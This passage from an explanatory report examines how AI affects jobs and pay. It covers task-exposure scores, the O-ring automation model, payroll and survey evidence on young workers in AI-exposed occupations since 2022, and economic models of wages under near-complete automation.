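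These savings depend on how easy it is to check the result. In the model, checking the last step reveals mistakes in any earlier one and takes no longer than if a person had done the earlier steps. That is plausible for a program that either runs or fails. An accountant who has to trace each total back to the receipts would save much less.

Some evidence suggests that firms already work this way. Demirer and colleagues found that AI was more likely to do a given step in workflows where it also did the neighbouring steps. AI did a smaller share of the work in workflows where the exposed steps were scattered than in others with the same overall exposure. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so for most occupations they had a language model supply it. They found similar patterns in business processes where practitioners had supplied the order.

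### The last task can become more valuable or worthless

In some jobs, one badly done task spoils all the others, as when a cook ruins a dish by getting one step wrong. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modelled such work by multiplying the qualities of the tasks instead of adding them. He named the model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this to a worker with a fixed amount of time. Suppose a bookkeeper spends 10 hours a week on each of four tasks. Quality is proportional to time, and 10 hours give a quality of 1, so output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If software takes over one task, the bookkeeper can spend 13.3 hours on each of the others:

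| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Output if software's quality is 1 | Output if it is 0.8 | Output if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 13.3 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 3 | 40 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | none | 1 | 0.4 | 0.06 |

If software takes over three of the four tasks and does each one 80% as well as the bookkeeper did, output still doubles, because the bookkeeper can concentrate on the fourth. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. The job's exposure score would be 75%, which would make it look as though most of the job was disappearing.

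By the same arithmetic, as AI improves, the value of the bookkeeper's work to the firm can first quadruple and then fall to zero. Suppose a unit of output brings in $1,500 a week, and ignore the cost of the software. Before automation, the firm earned $1,500 from the bookkeeper's work. With three tasks automated at quality 1, it earns $6,000, and it would earn nothing without someone to do the fourth. If software can then do the fourth task at quality 3, the firm can earn $4,500 without the bookkeeper, whose work now adds only $1,500. At quality 3.5 the bookkeeper adds $750, and at quality 4 nothing.

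The size of the gain depends on the assumption that four times as much time makes the work four times as good. If quality rose only with the square root of time, automating three tasks would double output instead of quadrupling it. Some tasks, such as explaining a set of accounts, hardly improve with more time. The firm will also need fewer bookkeepers, however productive each one is, unless enough customers buy the better or cheaper work.

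Firms can also redesign the job. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives the example of a radiologist who classifies images and advises other doctors. Once AI reads the images, the hospital could give the radiologist the extra work of monitoring the AI, or it could hire a specialist for that. In Demirer and colleagues' model, a broad job needs a worker with more skills, who must be paid more even for the hours spent on simple tasks. Splitting the job saves on pay but adds time for handing work over. The model doesn't predict whether AI will make jobs broader or narrower.

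### Driving and other narrow jobs

In the O-ring model, workers are protected only as long as some essential task still needs a person, so jobs with few tasks are less protected. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, from the economics newsletter aleximas, adds that firms have more reason to automate such jobs. Suppose a firm pays 100 people $60,000 each, and automating one task would cost $10 million. If the job consists of 20 equally long tasks, the firm saves at most 5% of its wage bill, or $300,000 a year, and takes at least 33 years to recover the cost. If that task is the only one left, the firm saves $6 million a year and recovers the cost in less than two years.

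Long-haul truck driving is close to a single-task job, since other people usually do the loading and planning. About 3 million Americans drive trucks, which Frey and Osborne list as a high-risk occupation. Companies such as Aurora and Kodiak now run driverless trucks commercially on a limited set of routes, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. A management consultant has a much higher exposure score than a truck driver but may be safer, because consulting combines research, analysis, presentations and dealing with clients.

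Low scores for manual work therefore mean only that a language model can't do it, and it would be a mistake to conclude that no machine can. The 2003 study of routine tasks made a similar mistake when it classed driving in traffic as work that computers would hardly affect.

Driving may still be easier to automate than most manual work. Millions of drivers do nearly the same thing with the same controls, so a company can spread the cost of development over a large market. Warehouse picking and packing has some of the same advantages, and some warehouses abroad already run around the clock with very few people. Plumbing and care work may be harder to automate, because a plumber works in a different kitchen every day and a care assistant has to lift people who may be frail or frightened.

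### How quickly scores go out of date

Eloundou and colleagues asked their raters to imagine a model that could read about 2,000 words at a time, knew nothing about the past year and could not see images. Today's chatbots can search the internet, read long documents and interpret pictures, so they already include much of the extra software the raters had in mind. If reconciling statements and entering invoices became directly exposed, the simplified bookkeeper's middle score would rise from 44% to 67% without any change in the job. Newer work, including Anthropic's measure and the tests of chained tasks, still uses the 2023 ratings.

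Rating the tasks again with better models doesn't solve the problem. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Yin and co-authors applied the same rating rules with three newer models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between them. Ratings were stable for purely physical and purely linguistic work, and varied most for supervisors and jobs that mix thinking with physical work.

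Some researchers test AI on real work instead of relying on raters' opinions. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. When it came out in 2025, the best agents completed 2.5% of them acceptably. That figure is too old to describe current agents, but researchers can repeat the test with each new model. Others combine several exposure scores, because the scores agree poorly with each other and none predicts unemployment risk well by itself.

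Gupta and Kumar try to measure how much of an entire workflow agents could do. They multiply AI's ability at each task by the share of the task that an agent could complete without human help, and then by an assumed rate of adoption. By 2030, 93% of the 236 occupations they studied would pass their threshold for moderate risk in the San Francisco Bay Area. Judges have some of the highest scores, although Tawil counts them among the workers who are probably safe for now.

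The 93% depends heavily on the adoption rate, which is about 91% in the Bay Area by 2030 under Gupta and Kumar's formula. At that rate, an occupation is classed as moderate risk if agents could do about 38% of its work. The estimate of what agents can do without help is also generous, because it relies on keywords in the task descriptions. For example, the score is lower for a task that involves negotiating with a client, but not for one that involves consulting a client to resolve a problem.

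## What AI has done to employment and pay since 2022

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, whose jobs are the most exposed to language models, unemployment fell from 2.9% to 2.4%. Unemployment could still reach the 10–20% that Amodei forecast by 2030, but over the past year it has moved in the opposite direction.

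Unemployment fell over the year because the labour force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one) shrank by a million. The number of unemployed people dropped by about 900,000, but the number of people with jobs also dropped, by about 120,000. If the same proportion of adults had been in the labour force as a year earlier, and none of the extra people had found work, the unemployment rate would have been about 5.1%. This estimate is pessimistic because an ageing population would have lowered the proportion anyway.

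Hiring is slow. The Bureau's separate survey of employers shows an average gain of 67,000 jobs a month over the year to October and a loss of 6,000 in November, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000. The economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), says even the recent average of 47,000 a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising, because net immigration is close to zero. Carl Weinberg of the consultancy High Frequency Economics argues in Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) that employers cannot add many jobs because most people who want one already have one.

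Pay does not fit Weinberg's account well. Rainey notes that hourly wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%. Employers competing hard for scarce workers would normally offer bigger raises. However, the broader measure of pay in the productivity statistics, which includes benefits, rose slightly faster than prices in the year to the third quarter.

Job changes in individual industries are only weak evidence of AI's effects, because they could have other causes. Finance, where much of the work is exposed to AI, has lost 129,000 jobs since May 2025. Manufacturing has gained 117,000 since December 2025, partly because companies are spending so much on equipment for AI.

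### Has AI sped up occupational change?

AI could move many people between occupations without changing total employment, so the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, compares how fast the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT's release with how fast it changed when computers and the internet were new. Its *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix was changing a little faster than in those periods, but that the acceleration had begun before AI came into wide use. Deming and colleagues likewise dated the recent rise in occupational churn to the years after 2019. The Budget Lab also found no relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and changes in its employment or unemployment.

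In June 2026, the Budget Lab's researchers still saw no major unemployment from AI and an impact similar to that of the internet's early days, according to *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* (Kelly, 2026).

The comparison with the internet is only mildly reassuring. Clerical and sales jobs kept shrinking for decades after computers and the internet arrived, so little change in the first few years is weak evidence about the eventual effect. An index of occupations also cannot show a change that affects only the youngest workers within each occupation.

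### The gap among workers aged 22 to 25

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for that kind of change in records from ADP, which runs payrolls for employers of more than 26 million American workers. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, using the 2023 ratings from GPT-4, and counted the workers of each age in each group.

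| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed fifths | +10% |

There are now 19% fewer young workers in occupations exposed to AI than there would be if their numbers had kept pace since 2022 with those of young workers in other occupations. For every 100 in 2022, there are now 89 instead of 110. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of job losses across the economy as a whole.

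A gap of this size can easily go unnoticed in national figures. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them were in exposed occupations in 2022. The missing jobs are therefore at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample, and many of the people who would have held them are working elsewhere.

### Fewer hires instead of more dismissals

Employers produced the gap mostly by hiring fewer young people. Since 2022, workers of all ages have become less likely to leave their jobs, and among young workers the decline was at least as large in exposed occupations as in others. If firms had been replacing junior staff with AI, more junior staff should have been leaving.

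Slower hiring quickly shrinks a young workforce. Suppose a firm employs 100 people aged 22 to 25. Each year 40% of them resign, are dismissed or turn 26, and the firm hires 40 replacements. If it starts hiring 30 a year instead, it will employ 90 people in this age group after one year, 84 after two and 80 after three, without any extra dismissals. AT&T shrank its force of young telephone operators in much the same way.

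People who could not get a first job in an AI-exposed occupation in 2023 are now in their late twenties. If they never entered one, an employment gap should be starting to appear among workers aged 26 to 30. In that age group, employment growth was about 5 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, a difference within the margin of error.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a study of unemployment insurance claims in California that found tentative signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in occupations exposed to AI.

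The kind of AI use also matters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of whether people hand whole tasks to Claude or work on them with it. They compared occupations one standard deviation apart in how often people handed tasks over. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 points less in the occupation where people did this more. That difference shrank steadily with age, and among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster where people worked with Claude more. This pattern is the strongest part of the case that AI is the cause, since something like a rise in interest rates would not be expected to produce it.

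Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge learned from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and makes knowledge gained through practice more valuable. In their data, young people's employment did grow more slowly in occupations that rely on formal knowledge, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant after they accounted for how many workers in each occupation had degrees.

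### Pay has hardly moved

In the basic task model, a fall in demand for a group's work lowers its pay and leaves its employment unchanged. American employers seem to have reduced employment instead of pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay growth between occupations exposed to AI and other occupations at any age.

Base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions, overtime and shares, which matter more in highly paid exposed jobs than in other jobs. Average pay can also mislead when hiring slows, because the remaining workers have more experience and higher salaries. To check for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at people who stayed with one employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, for older and younger workers alike. Starting pay for young hires was not clearly related to exposure.

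One explanation is that employers rarely cut salaries, even for new staff, so they change how many people they hire instead. Another is that gains and losses in pay could cancel out in an average across many occupations, since in Autor and Thompson's model losing easy tasks raises pay and losing expert tasks lowers it. The study of job adverts in 39 countries supports the second explanation, because it found small effects on pay in both directions.

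### Other things that changed between 2020 and 2022

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. Young people's prospects in office jobs could have worsened for several other reasons, and they tested some of these by allowing for other differences between occupations. For this they used firms with records back to 2018, and compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth:

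| Difference between occupations that the estimate allows for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | ±8 |
| Amount of remote work | −15 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | ±10 |
| All three | −8 | ±11 |

**Interest rates.** The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and firms tend to hire less when borrowing costs more. But the industries hurt most by higher rates, such as construction, have little exposure to AI, so allowing for interest rates leaves the gap unchanged. The gap also kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall. This adjustment may understate how much the 2022 increases affected software companies and consultancies, because its measure of sensitivity to rates comes from earlier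 episodes that mainly affected producers of goods.

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (Hill, 2026) concludes that newer research strengthens the evidence for AI's role but does not rule out this correction as part of the explanation. Overhiring can't be the whole explanation, because the payroll gap hardly changes when computer occupations are excluded and shrinks only slightly when technology firms are.

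The pandemic affected other exposed occupations too. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, because office jobs survived lockdowns better than most. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall had roughly undone the pandemic gain by November 2022, and the other 17 came after ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have stopped at the pre-pandemic level.

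That argument is incomplete, because firms that hired too many juniors in 2021 might need unusually few new ones for some years. If so, employment of people in their late twenties should have grown unusually fast in exposed occupations as those juniors got older. It grew no faster there than in other occupations, which makes overhiring a less likely explanation for the years since 2023.

Harvard economist David Deming thinks remote work is a more likely cause of the fall in junior hiring than AI. He points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT's release. A New York Fed analysis, which OPB also reports, found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among young workers. Beginners learn a lot from working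 beside colleagues, so an employer whose staff work from home has a reason to prefer experienced workers.

Economists disagree about how much of the gap remote work explains. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that adjusting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. In the payroll data, the same adjustment lowers the gap only from 18 points to 15. The gap also appears in jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could on payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a decline. They think the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts.

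Remote work explains the start of the decline better than AI does. It explains the continued widening of the gap less well, because remote work spread in 2020 and the gap was still growing in 2026. The two causes may be hard to separate, because firms that had adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt AI.

Controlling for the share of workers with a degree halves the gap, and the remaining estimate is barely statistically significant by a lenient standard. In the larger sample of firms, with records back to 2021, the same control reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 points could easily be due to chance. This is the most serious challenge to the finding, and how to interpret it depends on why graduates have done badly.

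If young graduates have struggled for reasons unrelated to AI, such as learning less while universities were closed, the smaller figure is the better estimate. But if AI made graduates less attractive to employers because it can do what they learned at university, adjusting for schooling removes part of the effect being measured. For example, if AI reduced hiring of junior accountants, lawyers and analysts alike, comparing accountants only with other graduates would show no effect. The data cannot show which explanation is right because they include hardly any graduate jobs with low exposure to AI. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.

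In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment among workers up to the age of 30 also fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed. This is evidence against poor schooling being the full explanation.

### Do ADP's clients represent the country?

ADP's payroll records cover large firms better than small ones and over-represent occupations exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared them with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. In the payroll data, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 points behind their employment in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the survey, it fell only 2 points behind, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

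The payroll data and the survey give similar results for professional services, information and finance, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differ for education, health and public administration, where the payroll data show a gap of 7 points but the survey shows young people's employment growing 25 points faster in exposed jobs than in others. Part of the difference arises because the Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration for the 2024 survey, which distorts comparisons with earlier years.

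The decline in office industries therefore looks real, but 19% is probably too high for the whole country. Some of the young people whom ADP's clients did not hire may have found similar work in hospitals, schools or small firms. Government employment records support the direction of the result, showing the same pattern by age and industry, according to a 2026 study by Lee Tucker published by the Census Bureau.

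### Slower job searches and lower-paid first jobs

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Cleveland Fed study, found that unemployment had risen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among young workers. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing or leaving jobs any faster than before.

The unemployment rate can rise this way without any extra dismissals. If 1% of an occupation's workers lose or leave their jobs each month and take three months to find another, about 3% are unemployed at any time. If they take four months, about 4% are.

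*Graduating into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, followed graduates by what they had studied. It gave each subject a score for AI exposure by averaging the exposure of the occupations its graduates had typically entered before language models spread. The score for accounting graduates, for example, would come mostly from the score for accountants. Because the score uses earlier graduates' jobs, it doesn't change when today's graduates react to AI by choosing different work.

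Initial employment among graduates of the subjects most exposed to AI fell by 5 percentage points, and their initial earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors* (Gioino, 2026) describes graduates of these subjects working in shops and restaurants instead of the office jobs they had trained for.

This matters more for pay than the payroll evidence does. Base pay within exposed occupations has hardly changed, but payroll averages for accountants, for example, exclude graduates who ended up working in a shop instead. A study that follows graduates by subject includes them. It also supports Autor's worry that the harm would appear in earnings before it appeared in unemployment.

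The rival causes apply here as well. Computer science, for example, leads to exposed jobs, but its graduates also lost out when technology companies cut back, and many exposed jobs can be done from home. Smith (2026), in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, from the Dallas Fed, argues that AI has reduced demand for workers in positions where it can do the tasks more efficiently, and that this is one of several reasons for the weak market.

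### Danish firms with and without chatbots

All of this evidence compares occupations or subjects and does not show whether the employers who stopped hiring were using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard could check, because Statistics Denmark linked their survey of chatbot use to official monthly records of earnings, hours and jobs. The records run to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

Using difference-in-differences, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had no effect on users' pay or hours. Their estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar people who did not use them, but they had earned about that much more before chatbots existed.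 Nearly 98% of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

The only outcome that changed was movement between occupations, with chatbot users more likely than non-users to have entered a new one since late 2022. Those who moved tended to enter better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 points faster than those of other Danish workers. Chatbots may have helped them do work they lacked experience in, as Autor hopes, but people who have just changed jobs also have more reason to use a chatbot.

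Early-career employment also fell in Denmark in several exposed occupations, including software development, customer support and marketing. Humlum and Vestergaard found that the decline had little to do with which workplaces had adopted chatbots. The share of young workers at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not fall relative to the share at workplaces that did not. Across the exposed occupations, the share of early-career workers fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from roughly 8%. On the least favourable reading of the estimates, adoption by workplaces could account for 0.14 points of that fall.

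The early date of the Danish records explains less of the difference between the Danish and American results than it seems to, because a substantial gap had already opened in the American payroll data by 2024. Labour law doesn't explain much of it either, since hiring and dismissing staff is about as easy in Denmark as in the US.

### Graduates looking for work in summer 2026

If AI is closing off entry-level jobs, the graduates of 2026 should have had an unusually hard time finding work. SIEPR puts unemployment among recent graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, well above the national rate. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) covers the months that followed, using the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate. Its sample is people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education.

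Unemployment among young graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, because so many people start looking for work at once. Fairlie and Wu therefore compared summer 2026 with the summers of the previous four years. They also compared young graduates with older graduates, and with young people who had no degree. Neither comparison showed a significant rise. Graduates who have stopped applying for jobs don't count as unemployed, so Fairlie and Wu repeated the analysis with everyone who said they wanted a job. This raised the rate by almost two percentage points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026.

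Fairlie and Wu did find some sign that graduates fared worse in occupations where remote work is common. This supports Deming's explanation.

Their result is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment, but it cannot rule out a moderate effect because the survey contains few recent graduates in any one month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to reproduce their payroll findings with the same survey and found it too noisy for small groups of workers.

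Several economists argue more broadly that AI is not the cause. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over the last three years among young workers both with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less exposed to AI. It also calculates that 85% of young graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly in recent years. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* (2026) adds that hiring has slowed even for teenagers' summer jobs, in industries that AI has barely affected.

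Graduates who cannot get office jobs may be competing with young people without degrees for work in shops and restaurants, which weakens the institute's first point. Such ripple effects are a less plausible explanation for a slowdown across the whole economy, which is part of any sensible account of the last three years.

Employ America, a think tank, dates the problem earlier still. Recent graduates have long been more likely than other workers to have a job, but this advantage has been shrinking since the 2010s. After a peak of 12.1 percentage points in summer 2021, it fell by 0.6 points before ChatGPT's release, then faster, by another point in the year after.

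### One graduate, several different results

These studies compare different groups and measure different outcomes, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong:

| Study | Comparison | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Occupations with high and low exposure | Young people hired by small or new firms |
| Kaymak | Unemployment in more and less exposed occupations | Graduates who have never had a job, and so have no occupation |
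| Orr and colleagues | College subjects with high and low exposure | Harm that affects all graduates equally |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Users and non-users of chatbots in the same occupation | Cuts by firms that have not adopted AI, and anything since 2024 |
| Fairlie and Wu | Summer 2026 and earlier summers | Graduates who took worse jobs |

A finance graduate who wanted to be a financial analyst but works in a café would affect each study's results differently. In the payroll data, her absence from an exposed occupation widens the gap. In the Census Bureau study, her café pay lowers the earnings of finance graduates. Fairlie and Wu count her as employed, so she does not add to unemployment. In the Danish study, her effect would depend on whether the bank that did not hire her encouraged its staff to use chatbots.

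The Danish result is the hardest to reconcile with an AI explanation, because the firms that use a technology ought to be the ones that need fewer people. Firms may have held back on hiring juniors because of what they expect AI to do, whether or not they use it yet. Klein Teeselink and Carey gave the same reason for job adverts falling more in countries where dismissing staff is difficult. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as one possible cause of the Danish decline, along with the state of the economy.

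The payroll data are weak evidence that actual use of AI matters. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the American states that use Claude most, and fell least in the states that use it least. But heavy-use states probably also have more technology companies and more remote work. ADP's records don't identify the firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not compare employers that use AI with employers that don't, as Humlum and Vestergaard did.

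## Where the past stops being a guide to AI

AI has so far changed employment and pay only modestly, but four years of records can't show what will happen if it becomes able to do most work. To predict that, optimists rely on earlier history. When a city's telephone exchange switched to dialling, restaurants and offices still had work that no machine could do, young women could learn it quickly, and girls at school had two or three years to train for something else. The argument from history assumes that machines will again leave many tasks to people, that people will be able to learn those tasks quickly and be better value than machines in them, and that change will be slow enough for new workers to choose other occupations.

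### Workers and horses

New technology increased the demand for horses for most of the nineteenth century, because railways carried more goods than ever and horses hauled them to and from the stations. The US had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900. Then trucks and tractors took over their work, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left.

In 1983 Leontief predicted that workers would lose their importance in production as horses had. A century of rising demand did not protect horses, because they supplied mostly pulling power, engines supplied it more cheaply, and a farmer keeps a working horse only while its work is worth more than its feed.

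People can do far more kinds of work than horses, so a machine would need a very wide range of abilities to displace people as machines displaced horses. Language models already write, program, draft contracts and keep accounts, which is why Amodei doubts that people shut out of one office job could simply move to another.

Language models can't do physical work, which *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work* models as a complement to thinking. An AI system could design a thousand kitchens in an afternoon, but the designs are worth little until somebody fits the kitchens. Each further advance in AI therefore adds less to output, and workers move towards physical jobs. Wages may rise for a while and then fall as automation goes further, and physical jobs protect workers only until robots can do them too.

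The usual reply to Leontief is that people, unlike horses, own assets, vote and buy things. If machines earn most of the income, people can live on income from shares or on benefits funded by taxes they vote for, and firms will still need customers.

Ownership helps mainly those who already have savings. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on wealth after full automation, points out that the sultan of Oman can buy a direct stake in a private AI company, but ordinary Americans can't do so through their pension accounts. Anthropic has since listed its shares, but anyone who had to wait for the listing missed the earlier growth. The essay argues that, unless the rich become exceptionally generous, only a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality. Votes count only within a country, so a voter in Mozambique can't tax a data centre in Texas. Poor countries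 would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import machines and know-how that make their workers more productive.

Firms' need for customers protects jobs less than it might seem to. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models an industry in which each firm keeps all the savings from replacing a worker but bears only part of the lost sales. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year, AI could do the job for $30,000, and the worker would spend $40,000 less on the industry's products after being dismissed. A company that made all of those products would save $20,000 but lose $40,000 in sales. If ten equal companies made them, the one that dismissed the worker would save $20,000 and lose only $4,000 in sales, so all ten would have a reason to automate.

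In the same model, displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs and push wages down towards $30,000. Firms then no longer have a reason to automate, but the people who still have jobs earn little more than the AI would cost. How far this reduces total demand depends on what happens to the money that firms save. If shareholders spend or invest all of it, demand holds up, although firms will sell more of what shareholders want and less of what workers want.

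### Employed, though AI is better at everything

People can stay employed even if AI does every task better than they do. Suppose a computer running AI and a bookkeeper can each do two kinds of work:

| Work done in an hour | Bookkeeper | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Bank statements reconciled | 6 | 120 |
| Client calls handled | 4 | 12 |

The computer reconciles statements 20 times as fast as the bookkeeper but handles calls only three times as fast. If she spends an hour on four calls, the firm frees 20 minutes of computer time, enough to reconcile 40 statements. She could have reconciled only six in that hour. The firm therefore gains by giving her the calls, as long as computer time is scarce. Economists say she has a comparative advantage in calls, because she gives up less other work to handle them than the computer would.

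The same arithmetic limits her pay, because the firm won't pay her more for four calls than it would pay for 20 minutes of computer time. If the computer costs $90 an hour, she can earn up to $30. If the price falls to $9, she can earn at most $3, even though she is as good at her job as before. Comparative advantage guarantees that her work has some value, but not that she can live on her wage.

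Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives this cap for an economy in which AI can do all work. He also argues that, contrary to a common misreading, comparative advantage does not require both AI and people to specialise, so it does not guarantee that people keep some essential tasks to themselves. In the textbook example of two trading countries, if one is much larger, only the smaller one specialises. The larger one makes both goods, and its costs set their prices. As computing grows, AI becomes like the larger country. If only people did some essential task, that task would hold back the economy as output of everything else expanded, so it would become worthwhile to use AI for it too.

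The cap is higher when someone has to check the AI's work. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), a firm gives a task to AI only if the computing and the human review together cost no more than a person doing the task. For a task that takes a person an hour, this gives:

highest wage at which a person keeps the task = cost of computing ÷ (1 − hours of review)

If the computing needed to do an hour of a person's work costs $15 and nobody needs to check the result, the person can earn up to $15 an hour. If someone on the same wage has to review the result for 15 minutes, the limit is $20, and with 30 minutes of review it is $30. The limit therefore falls as AI becomes more reliable, even if the price of computing doesn't change. That price can also rise, because all firms compete for the same chips, and firms would then keep more tasks with people.

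Comparing one person with one AI system can also mislead, because most people work in teams. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives an example in which coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. The product needs both skills and the weaker one holds it back, so either kind of worker alone has a combined score of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both skills and scores 5. Coders' pay rises from 1.49 to 4.13 when writers join them, although the coders are no better at coding. An AI that scored 4 at both skills would beat any of these people working alone, but the mixed team would still produce more than an equally large and equally well-coordinated team of copies of that AI.

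People's advantage over AI could disappear suddenly if AI systems learned to work together better than people do. People lose information when they hand work to each other, so beyond a certain size a firm's output per worker falls. In one example, a firm whose members score 0.75 on coordination does best with six workers. At 0.9 the best size is about 17, at 0.99 it is 174, and at 1 there is no limit. Copies of one model might coordinate that well, since they can pass each other their complete working notes. Firms made up mostly of AI could then outcompete firms made up of people, and employment would fall abruptly instead of task by task.

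Imas and colleagues think today's AI agents are still poor at working together. They cite tests from 2025 in which teams of agents failed on 41–87% of tasks. Companies have since run thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems, but OpenAI's researchers report that agents easily fall back into working independently instead of dividing up the work.

### What models of near-complete automation predict

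The task model used to study earlier automation assumes that every group of workers keeps some tasks. Economists have recently built models without that assumption to study how pay would change under artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people do.

Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that AI can do any work with enough computing and that computing capacity grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy or delivering goods. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it, and he suggests this may include hospitality, the arts and the work of judges. In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, so output grows in step with computing capacity. People still add to output, but each adds only as much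 as the computing that could replace them.

Suppose 100 people each do work that one unit of computing could do, and each unit produces $100 a day:

| Units of computing | Total output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $20,000 | $100 | 50% |
| 900 | $100,000 | $100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $1,000,000 | $100 | 1% |

Workers don't get poorer in this example, but almost all of the growth goes to whoever owns the computers. Supplementary work doesn't change this, because firms leave it to people only while people are cheaper than computing and would automate it if pay rose a lot.

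Restrepo also proves that total wages in his model never fall below their level before AI, though individual groups of workers can still lose. Workers could in principle set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so competitive employers have to pay them at least that much in total. The proof fails if workers in the zone would have to compete with AI firms for something scarce, such as land or energy, though Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of both. If AI also does scientific research, his equations imply that wages rise with technology, but the labour share still falls to zero.

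*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. The range of tasks that machines can do widens every year. The outcome depends on whether human work has a most difficult task, after which nothing is left to automate:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Each year machines take over 1% of the tasks that people still do | Grow by about 2% a year, along with output |
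| AGI in 20 years | Machines reach the most difficult human task | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| AGI in five years | The same, but faster | Collapse after about three years |
| Burst of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover after about nine years |

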